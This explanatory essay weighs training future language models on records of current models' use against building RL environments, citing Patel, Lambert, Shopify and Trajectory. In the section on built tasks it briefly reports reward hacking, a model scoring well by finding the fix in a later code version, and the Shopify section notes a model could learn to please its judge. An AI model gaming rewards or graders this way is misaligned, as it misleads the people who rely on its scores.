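# Training the next AI model on records of how the current one is used

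## Where records of use could enter training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A few companies, called labs, train the strongest models and run them for customers, who use them to write software, draft contracts or search through documents. Each session leaves a record, which engineers call a trace, of what the customer asked for, what the model wrote, which tools it called, what those tools returned and what the customer did next. Most models in service don't learn from their traces while they work, but a lab can keep the traces and use them to train a later model, and some labs now do. Where in the training process a trace can enter, and in what form, affect whether the later model improves, how long that takes and who profits.

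### How a lab builds a model

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. They store what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) publishes the full recipe for a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the largest has about 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file. Training changes the weights in this file, but using the model does not.

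The basic method of training is next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible continuation; the training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, the program tries to make this sum small:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after seeing all the earlier tokens. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so the model learns most from text it predicted badly.

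Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The K2 Team trained its flagship model to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in sequences that grew to 512,000 tokens. At this stage the team added records of models working with tools. Mid-training produces the base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant or agent (a model that carries out a task by calling tools). Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and the training program makes the successful behaviour more likely. The developer then tests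 the model for safety and releases it.

The boundaries between these stages are not fixed. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that mid-training has no standard definition and define it as any phase between pre-training and fine-tuning that is shorter than the first and longer than the second. Companies also differ in how they describe their stages. Anthropic mentions only pre-training and post-training in its summary of how it made Claude Sonnet 5.5, while xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists "targeted midtraining" and, in a footnote, "supplemental training" on data from the coding tool Cursor. Varun Singh, who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, points out in *The Base Model is Dead* (2026) that conversations and agent traces now appear at every stage. He puts less weight on the stage names and prefers to ask whether a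 model is learning from supplied text or from feedback on its own attempts.

The stage at which traces enter training still matters. Developers usually pre-train on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which are too short to hold a long working session. They also normally train on every token, which is awkward for a document that several parties wrote. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for placing traces in mid-training at NVIDIA, where they used sequences of 256,000 tokens.

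### One trace, from request to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair a sales report. The report shows the average value of an order for each day, and it crashes on days without orders. The finished trace looks like this:

| What the trace contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a list of available tools | The maker of the coding tool |
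| A request to stop the report crashing on days without orders | The user |
| A short plan and a command to open the report's source file | The model |
| The contents of the file | The machine, returning code by the shop's programmers |
| A command to run the tests | The model |
| Test results: 41 pass, one fails with a division by zero | The machine |
| An edit that makes the average zero on empty days, and a new test that expects zero | The model |
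| Test results: all 43 pass | The machine |
| A summary of the repair | The model |
| Two changed lines: the code and the new test now use "no value" in place of zero | The user |
| The merge, which adds the repair to the shop's shared code | The user |

All 43 tests passed, so the job was finished by the automated measure. The user noticed that a zero for an empty day would lower the monthly average, a mistake that no test covered. The two changed lines are the only evidence of that mistake, and nobody wrote down the reason for the change.

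Real sessions have much the same structure. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 of them from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls for each prompt, so users write a small part of the record. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work at about half of all prompts, and only 59% of the code that the agents produced remained in the code that users saved. These figures probably make the agents look better than they were, since a developer who threw away all of an agent's work left no log to collect.

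People often judge a piece of work outside the conversation that produced it. In the example, a lab that stored only the exchange between user and agent would see a successful repair and miss the correction. Baumann and colleagues could trace each line of code to a human or an agent because the logging software tied each session to the project's version history. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 635,886 agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, including failed ones, likewise links the step-by-step log to the pull request, the proposal through which a change reaches the shared code.

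Which parts of a trace the model should learn to produce also depends on who wrote them. A developer can multiply each term of the sum above by a mask, set to 1 for tokens the model should imitate and 0 for the rest. The model still sees tokens with a mask of 0 as context but isn't trained to predict them. Singhal and colleagues compared two versions of a mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, using traces that were mostly synthetic. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on both tool outputs and the agent's own turns solved 27.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, while the model trained on the agent's turns alone solved 37.8%. Each version ran only once, but the gap is far larger than the one or two points the researchers attributed to chance.

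Applying the better recipe mechanically to the sales report would reinforce the model's mistake. The lab would train only on the model's turns, which contain the zero, and mask out the user's correction. To learn from this trace, the lab has to use the user's two lines, which it can do in several ways.

### Four things that people call learning

An agent can benefit from the correction without any training. It might keep the correction as text, by saving a note that empty days take "no value" and reading it at the start of the next session. Within a session, the conversation so far serves the same purpose. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the memory in Anthropic's Claude as a separate database of information from chats, which the product consults when needed while the weights stay frozen. Such memory is easy to undo, because deleting the note removes what the agent "learned".

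Online learning updates a model's weights from its use while it is in service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, the assistant no longer has the weights that safety testers examined. Cursor's autocomplete model already learns this way, but only to predict which edits users will accept. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

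Customer-specific fine-tuning also changes weights, but only for the customer whose traces it uses, so the shop would get a model adapted to its own code and habits and its competitors would not benefit. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the main model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights. Google lets customers do this with its Gemini models. A separate copy of the model for each customer costs far more to run, because a model runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a private copy used by one person could be a hundred times less computationally efficient, whereas a large company could keep its copy busy. In pooled learning, the opposite arrangement, traces from many customers improve one model that all of them use.

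In indirect learning, the lab stores the trace of the sales report, perhaps for months, and uses it with many other traces to train a successor, while the model in service stays the same. This is the main route from customers' traces to a new base model, and it takes different forms depending on what the lab trains on.

One option is to train the new model on the text of the trace itself. The lab cleans the trace, masks what the new model should not imitate and runs next-token prediction on the rest. Patel doubts that this is a sensible target, at least for a model that is supposed to learn on the job, because people improve at their work by keeping a few lessons from it rather than memorising a transcript of each day. His objection applies most to training on every token. A masked trace of a good repair can still show the new model how to search, test and edit.

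The other option is derived data, which the lab makes from the trace and trains on instead. The lab could turn the sales report trace into a reward, such as a moderately good score for the agent's edit, since the user kept most of it and changed two lines. It could also make a task in which a new model starts from the broken report and has to pass the user's corrected test. Or it could have a model write a general lesson without using any of the shop's code, for example that an average over an empty set has no value and programmers should not record it as zero.

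These definitions are somewhat harder to apply to a model that its maker replaces every few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. It is more useful to class this as online learning than as frequent updates to an ordinary frozen model, because data from the version in service adjust that same version's weights. In indirect learning, traces of one model help to train a different one. Cursor's model does resemble a frozen one in that its weights stay fixed between releases and Cursor tests each version before releasing it. Cursor's use of rewards also shows that online learning, like indirect learning, can use derived data. The learning is pooled for now, although Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for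 single organisations.

### What a useful loop requires

Four conditions have to hold before a lab gains anything by feeding traces into its next model.

The lab needs permission to train on these records. In *How do you use personal data in model training*, Anthropic refers to chats and coding sessions that users "have allowed us to use" and promises to separate them from the user's identity before using them. The user's consent may not be enough for a coding trace, because the machine's part of the record reproduces code that belongs to an employer.

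The traces must contain something the new model would not learn elsewhere. The agent's first steps in the sales-report trace, opening a file and running tests, resemble countless others. The two changed lines are the valuable part, but one example will hardly change a model, because training adjusts the weights in small steps and needs many examples of the same thing. Patel makes this point about online learning, but it applies to any training on traces. Other users would have to make similar corrections, and the lab would have to recognise them as similar.

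Traces must also arrive in time. A trace that comes in after the lab has fixed its pre-training data can still enter at mid-training or post-training, but if it misses those too, it has to wait for another model. Waiting makes traces less useful, because they document the errors of the model that made them, and a correction loses its use once new models no longer make the mistake. In the collection by Baumann and colleagues, the share of agents' code that survived rose from 44% in the April 2026 release to 59% in September's, though the mix of tools and projects also changed, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

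Last, the traces must be worth more to the lab than they cost. The lab pays to store, clean, filter and train on them, and may also have to pay for permission. Patel expects labs to subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, especially where the work is difficult and economically important. A trace's value depends on the alternatives, which are plentiful. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, and NVIDIA's recipe draws on more than a million agent sessions, most of them synthetic. A lab with that much material has little reason to pay for another customer debugging session unless it contains something like the shop programmer's two lines.

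## The case for learning from deployment

The shop programmer's two lines were useful because no test covered the mistake they fixed. Some researchers and company founders believe that most of what models still have to learn is knowledge like this, which people have from doing the work and nobody can turn into a training exercise in advance. They therefore expect use to become the main way models improve. Patel made the fullest case in two essays, published in June and August 2026. In 2025, according to Transformer, he had called models' inability to learn on the job a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within the next few years. The June essay describes what a solution might look like by the end of 2027.

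### Work that cannot be replayed

Patel begins by noting that the labs now spend heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks whose results a program can check. They hope that a model trained on millions of such tasks will acquire general skills, such as recovering from its own errors during weeks of work, and apply them in fields it wasn't trained in.

Patel thinks a task must have both a checkable result and what he calls grindability, which means that a lab can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Coding meets this condition because a lab can make a thousand copies of a software project with a missing feature, set an agent to work on each, and reinforce whatever the successful agents did. An order on Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents going through the same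 checkout. Patel thinks this difference is an underrated reason why, as of June 2026, models were learning to operate ordinary websites and programs much more slowly than they learned to code.

Computer use is a shaky example, though. Patel lists other causes of the slow progress, including a shortage of good image and video data in pre-training. He also expects that coding agents will eventually be able to build faithful copies of common applications, which would make computer use grindable too. His argument depends more on work that nobody could copy this way, such as winning a court case, building a company or helping a candidate win an election. The result takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered.

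Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a broader version of this premise. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations from experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". That seems too strong for coding, where labs such as NVIDIA already train agents on mostly synthetic sessions, but more plausible for elections.

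If skills learned in simulators carry over well to other work, labs will need much less from their customers. Patel treats how well they carry over as an open empirical question, and his evidence for doubt is thin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

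The premise also makes it harder to train on traces. A lawyer's session with a model ends when the lawyer accepts the draft, months before the court rules, so the trace would show the lawyer's edits but not the ruling. Even a lab that knew the ruling would have only one case and couldn't tell which paragraph made the difference. Patel sees this problem and concludes that models will have to learn from far fewer examples than they need today.

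### Experience that goes unused

Patel estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to inference, the running of models for users. He objects that this does almost nothing to improve the models, although a lab could learn from deployment what organisations want from its model and which mistakes the model makes there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

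Learning from deployment also has an economic advantage. In reinforcement learning, the lab pays for every attempt the model makes, whereas in deployment customers pay for the attempts and often correct them too. The lab would still have to pay for the training itself, but deployment gives it raw material that it would otherwise have to buy or generate. Cursor already trains on its users' reactions, and xAI used Cursor data for Grok 4.5.

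Ronak Malde, who trained a coding model at the start-up Windsurf and now runs a company called Trajectory, bases the same complaint on benchmarks. In *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), AI Engineer's written version of one of his talks, he argues that models used to take years to master a new benchmark and now take months. The remaining tasks are expensive because some take a day or longer, and spending more on them does not make them resemble what users need. Meanwhile, Malde estimates that inference uses hundreds of trillions of tokens a day.

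Even 200 trillion tokens would be about thirteen times what the K2 Team used to pre-train its flagship model, but the volume of inference is a poor measure of how much a new model could learn from it. Malde does not say what his figure counts. An agent typically rereads the conversation before each step, so a total that includes input would count the same text many times. Much of the rest would record routine work, like the opening steps of the sales-report repair.

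### What notes can carry

None of this would require training if a model could keep its lessons outside its weights. New employees often need six months to become productive, and Patel suggests that if a model's context (the text it can take into account at once) could hold six months of work, changing the weights might be unnecessary.

One of his reasons for doubt is memory. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, every token of context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. Training compresses far more. The model's weights take 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens:

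(70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits) ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. Patel thinks the weights' compression also helps a learner to generalise. He points to several working methods for shrinking what a model stores about its context, so the memory problem may be temporary.

Patel has a different argument against written notes, which take up very little memory. In his August essay, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. However long the line, he says, no set of notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt. In *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026), Malika Aubakirova and Matt Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz make a similar point about knowledge that is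 hard to put into words, such as the visual texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless artefact in a medical scan. They also compare a model with perfect retrieval to an enormous filing cabinet, which can return any fact without having to find the patterns that connect the facts.

The saxophone comparison is persuasive for skills that a model lacks altogether. Much office work is closer to the sales report, where the agent could already write the code and a one-line note would have been enough. Aubakirova and Bornstein concede that giving a fixed model the right text works, and that there is a compelling argument that it will remain the better approach.

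Continual Learning Bench tests whether systems improve with experience by running each one twice, once with what it retained from earlier tasks and once without, and counting the difference as learning. Snorkel AI reports that plain in-context learning beat more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much for a third of the gain. When the benchmark launched, the best systems reached a normalised gain of only about 25%. Systems that rely on memory outside the weights evidently fail to learn much of what they could, but these results don't show that updating the weights would work better.

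### What would follow for labs and customers

If the premises hold, Patel expects the order of development to change, with training before release serving mainly to make the model competent enough to start gaining experience. In his picture of late 2027, a model works alongside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the lab transfers what the model learned that week into the base model's weights, perhaps by self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own better-informed predictions. The model can then take on slightly harder or less familiar work, which gives it new things to learn.

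He infers that the leading lab's advantage would grow. The best model attracts more people with harder work, their feedback improves it, and the improvement attracts more of them. This depends on pooling what is learned from different customers. If the learning is specific to each customer, the lab benefits because customers find it harder to switch, as they would give up a model adapted to their business.

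Labs would also have a reason to release their best models sooner. Patel's example is Mythos, which Anthropic used internally from February 2026 and released to the public in June. A competitor with a somewhat weaker model could have spent those four months learning from customers. Anthropic's staff presumably produced plenty of useful records, but a lab's own employees do a much narrower range of work than its customers.

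Finally, customers would come under pressure to share their sessions. Patel suggests that labs, besides offering subsidies, might withhold their best models from companies that do not let them train on those sessions. He expects companies to resist being locked in, but they would have to weigh their independence against a model that improves every time they use it.

### Companies that sell the idea

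Several of the people who make this case have a commercial interest in it. Malde's company, Trajectory, sells software that records traces, corrections and edits from a company's AI product and uses them to improve the product's model and the tools and instructions around it. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, customers decide which data enter training and test each update before it goes live. In Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*, Malde promises to unlock "the signal already sitting in product usage" and names the legal AI company Harvey among the firm's partners. A company profile on Simplify lists another $40 million raised two months after the $15 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that valued Trajectory at $300 million.

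Other companies sell related products. Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, puts a team's knowledge into a model's weights to give the model a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Baseten provides the infrastructure for running models whose weights keep changing, and has worked on it with Trajectory.

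Investors find the idea promising enough to fund, but that is weak evidence that it works. Trajectory and Engram also offer mostly customer-specific learning. Their success would show that companies gain from training on their own traces, and it might even leave the large labs with fewer traces to pool.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Patel's premises support putting lessons from use into a model's weights, but they don't establish how often a lab has to do it. The strong claim is that labs will update a shared model from everyone's daily use, and that this will improve models more than anything done before release. This requires pooled online learning across every kind of work. The weak claim is that the next base model will be better if the lab trains it partly on records of the current one's use, and indirect learning is enough for that.

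Patel concedes two problems that mainly affect the strong claim. One is that weight updates need many examples. He estimates that models need roughly a million times as many as people do. Every online-learning product so far has therefore had to learn one thing from a great many users, as Cursor's autocomplete does. A new employee might learn how a whole company works from its sessions, but those sessions are too few to make a model more capable. A lab that trains a new base model can at least collect similar corrections from many customers over several months, although it will still miss whatever is peculiar to one customer.

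The other problem is merging. If each customer's use updates a separate copy of the model, someone has to combine the copies, and their updates can change the same weights in conflicting ways. Patel grants that this may be harder than updating one customer's copy. He expects researchers to solve it "in due time" but does not say how.

Repeated updates cause problems even without merging. Patel discussed the question with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, gives their answers. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that after hundreds of small updates by imitation or distillation, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.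 O'Neill's admission is more credible because Baseten sells tools for this kind of training. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that a base model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why labs still train new ones. His explanation favours the weak claim, since a lab can mix stored traces with all its other data when it trains a new model.

Malde's account of his own work also fits the weak claim better. He calls the present stage "pseudo-continual" because data arrive through use, but Trajectory trains on them in batches and then uploads the new model. He says learning in real time is still far away, partly because it is hard to bring together thousands of sessions before the model that produced them is out of date.

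Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is often counted among the supporters of learning from deployment, but he supports it for a kind of learner that nobody has built yet. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he compared a future superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and has to go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He said its deployment would involve "some kind of a learning trial-and-error period". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that copies of the model in different jobs might combine what they learn. Sutskever replied by discussing economic growth and did not say whether this would work. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

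Patel has since forecast superintelligence by 2030, chiefly because he expects AI systems to take over AI research (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He still says that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot be his video editor (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). But he now expects automated research to produce better models in general, whether or not labs first learn to train on everyone's daily work.

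In the same discussion he describes a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. But the datasets were public and probably contained few customer traces, so the study could not measure what such traces would add.

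## The case against relying on customer traces

Some researchers expect agents to improve the way pre-training data has, without help from customers. The labs would create the practice material themselves, and longer contexts and better memory would supply whatever knowledge is specific to one job. Several start-up founders disagree with Patel for a different reason. They agree that customers' sessions contain lessons worth training on, but they expect the companies that produce the sessions to do the training and keep the result.

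### Giving the model more to read

Patel had complained that models did a middling job of tidying transcripts and picking clips for his podcast, and that they never improved however much he adjusted his instructions. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI replied in 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he thought people hadn't given the models enough information. He knew of no one who had put all the relevant background to their job into a form that a model could easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything on Interconnects came to only about 500,000 tokens, which an existing model could have taken in at once, but Lambert had never tried it. He was willing to bet that a model given every post, labelled by topic and performance, would give useful advice.

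He therefore called Patel's problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Contexts were growing, reasoning models had become much better at using them, and chat products were adding memory and connections to people's work. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He saw no reason why a useful model had to learn the way people do.

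Patel himself gives the labs' argument that models need far more examples than people do, but a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. By this reasoning, how quickly the model learns within a session matters more, and reinforcement learning has been improving that.

Lambert's reply works well for jobs like Patel's, where much of what the model lacks is a record of past work and the owner's taste. It works less well where the model has the record but doesn't search it for the right things, a problem Dan Biderman, a co-founder of Engram, raises in his interview with Sequoia Capital. In the sales report example, a saved note about empty days helps only if the agent searches for it. The modest scores on Continual Learning Bench also suggest that memory systems still needed much improvement. Lambert makes an exception for work such as new biological research,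 for which he thinks models must learn some skills from scratch.

### Practice that labs can buy

Labs already teach such skills with tasks that they build or buy. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at labs and at the start-ups that supply them. Much of the trade is in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulations where a model can act and see the effects. Each task comes with a grader that checks the result. An agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a clone of Airbnb. Programming and mathematics tasks came first, but demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

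Labs can produce coding tasks largely automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the makers of SWE-rebench built their public collection. They started with 450,000 GitHub pull requests and kept the merged ones that added or changed tests. A model worked out how to install each project, and the makers ran the tests before and after applying the developers' fix. They accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This process produced 21,336 tasks, from about 5% of the pull requests, without requiring any AI company's customers to share their sessions.

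Barber and Denain's sources say a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and grade answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

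These sums are still small beside the cost of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what a lab spends when a model makes 64 attempts at one task:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The estimate may be high, because Mechanize sells environments and wants labs to pay more for good ones, and a lab running its own model probably pays less than $15 per million tokens. Even so, it weakens the economic argument for traces. A customer's session may cost the lab nothing, but if it makes a poor exercise, the lab wastes far more on computing than it saved by getting the session free.

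Many customer sessions would make poor training tasks. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's sources wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested that a lab might drop a task once the rate reached about 70%. A lab can select purpose-built tasks in that range, but customers bring work they expect the model to manage. In *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam, who founded Trajectory with Malde, points out that people who see a product fail at something stop asking for it. He finds requests at the edge of a model's ability the most exciting to train on, but his observation implies that they are scarce.

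According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a lab can improve its models substantially after pre-training, although post-training can also draw on users' conversations.

Built tasks also have faults. Barber and Denain's sources worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job, for instance by finding the fix in a later version of the code. The graders can also be wrong. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of the benchmark's problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.

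### What environments leave out

Patel's main objection is that nobody can rerun a trial or an election. A supporter of environments can answer that a lab doesn't need to, because it can pay lawyers to write a case file and a rubric (a marking scheme), then have a model grade each brief against the rubric. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who write such material in many professions. They also suggest rewarding individual steps when the final result takes too long. The model being trained would learn to write briefs that experienced lawyers approve of, which may not be the ones that win. But customer traces don't usually show who won either, because the sessions end before the verdict.

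An AI lab can sometimes get feedback from the real world without customers. Periodic Labs is building a physical laboratory so that it can use the results of real experiments as rewards. This is slow and expensive, since one biological experiment can take hours or days and cost thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

Patel also complained that cloning applications takes too much labour, but that may be changing. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average cost of about $4 for each environment that coding agents build with a system called AutoEnv. However, a researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that everyone uses AI to produce buggy copies of websites, and that these are useless for training.

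The reply depends most on whether skills learned on tasks built for training carry over to other work, and the public evidence is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. *The Training Grounds* warns that an agent trained only in clean, predictable environments "falls apart in production". A lab could make its environments messier, but it would first have to know how real work goes wrong, and customers' sessions are an obvious source of that information.

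Some labs are willing to pay for records of use. 硅星人Pro reports that sellers in China quote as much as 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one trace of user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a full recording of a piece of work. A friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app to drop the product and sell its data. These are asking prices from industry insiders, but they are close to what labs pay for a built task. Chinese labs also buy material from experts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

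The spending on environments shows that a lab without traces has a workable alternative, at least for coding and routine office work. A lab would also buy environments if it wanted to train on its customers' sessions but couldn't get permission, so the spending doesn't show that labs have no use for traces.

### Companies that train on their own traces

Even a lab with permission to use every company's traces would have trouble putting all their lessons into one model. Engram's other founder, Jessy Lin, told Sequoia Capital that much of what people want a model to learn is private, and that some of it conflicts because companies want the same task done differently. For a day without orders, one shop may want "no value" and another a zero. Patel similarly concedes that knowledge of a particular organisation won't fit into a shared training run. Baseten (2026) adds that the more a model already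 covers, the more new training interferes with it, so a narrow model is easier to keep updating.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, let companies do this without a lab's help. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that it takes a fraction of the resources of frontier training. Mercor now sells its data and evaluations to such companies as well as to the labs.

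Shopify, which runs software for millions of online merchants, has described in detail its own system for training an agent that answers merchants' questions, such as which products are almost out of stock. The agent writes a query in GraphQL (a language for requesting data), runs it on the merchant's store and explains the result.

Shopify's engineers first define quality in a rubric covering completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Two product experts independently use it to score 25 random conversations. The engineers measure the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. A value around 0.2 means the rubric is ambiguous and needs rewriting. The engineers then adjust the instructions of a language model, the judge, until it scores conversations much as the experts do. They test the judge by deliberately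 making the agent worse at one thing and checking that the matching score falls.

At first the engineers use the judge to improve the agent's instructions and tools. When that stops helping, they collect anonymised conversations that the judge scored badly. Several of the strongest general models criticise each conversation, and the system merges their criticisms into one hint and replays the conversation with that hint. If the judge approves the new attempt, it becomes training data; otherwise a human annotator corrects it. Every day, the engineers fine-tune a smaller model on the repaired conversations, including earlier ones so that it keeps what it learned from them. They follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each request several times and the judge's scores determine which answers to reinforce.

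Shopify estimates that running the agent's traffic could cost $27 million a year on a frontier model and closer to $1 million on Shopify's own model. Its engineers also replaced the agent's standing instructions, about 6,000 tokens long, with 1,500 specially trained tokens, which cut the time to a complete answer by 38% in a load test. The savings are plausible, but a small model is cheap to run even if it doesn't learn from traffic every day.

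The company also says its model gives better answers than frontier models, but it publishes no scores. The judge that measures quality also supplies the training reward, so the model could learn to score higher with the judge without giving better answers. If the judge misses a mistake, as the tests missed the zero in the sales report, that mistake would not enter the loop.

Shopify still depends on frontier models to critique the failures its own model learns from. It also pools conversations from many merchants, so its relationship to them is much like an AI lab's relationship to Shopify.

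Other companies can buy this kind of training. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, by Applied Compute's head of platform research (Denton, 2026), gives results for self-distillation, with hints supplying the extra information. In one experiment, a coding agent often kept working without submitting its answer. The researchers trained it on stored traces with a general hint to finish, and the share of tasks it submitted rose from about 22% to 60%, while its code passed the tests as often as before. In another, a customer needed links in an unusual format. With hints written for each session, the agent got the format right about 80% of the time, up from 15%, whereas a general hint helped much less. Both results concern the agent's habits, and teaching a skill the model lacks may be harder.

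Denton says many companies are still at the stage of handing over a single batch of traces. Karanam finds that companies often record an agent's main actions but discard its tool calls. He also warns against relying on thumbs-up ratings, because users of coding agents accept nearly everything the agent produces and discover the damage several changes later. Edits and retries are better evidence because they can show what the right answer was.

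Trajectory trains only some lessons into the model. Karanam would train on a tool call that keeps failing, since that matters to everyone, but would leave one user's dislike of a feature in the context. This division makes the customers' claim more modest. A lab would want the failures that matter to everyone for its next base model, and a company that keeps them private gains only until the lab finds them some other way.

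Engram trains a small set of extra weights for each team and works with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Biderman says its models can answer some questions in 100 tokens, where the best frontier models would use 100,000. That difference would be a strong reason to train even if notes worked equally well, but the example comes from a vendor. He also expects general models to catch up with some of the custom abilities after three to six months. Applied Compute, like Engram and Trajectory, has a commercial interest in this kind of training.

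### What remains in dispute

The most basic disagreement between Patel, Lambert and the start-ups advocating customer-owned models is over what traces add. Patel expects traces to make a model more capable in general, Lambert expects context to supply most of what they contain, and the start-ups expect the main benefit to stay within one company. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same computing budget, one on traces and the other on tasks built for training, and compare them on work new to both.

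The two approaches also differ in speed. Patel wants a model to learn from each week's work at the end of the week, and Shopify trains daily. A lab that relies on environments can wait until its next release. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

Who may use the traces depends partly on what counts as using them. Karanam proposes to measure the statistical pattern of customers' data and generate artificial sessions that match it, so that no model trains directly on the originals. A customer who had refused permission for training might not see much difference between this and training on the originals. Environments avoid most of this problem, since paid experts write many of the tasks.

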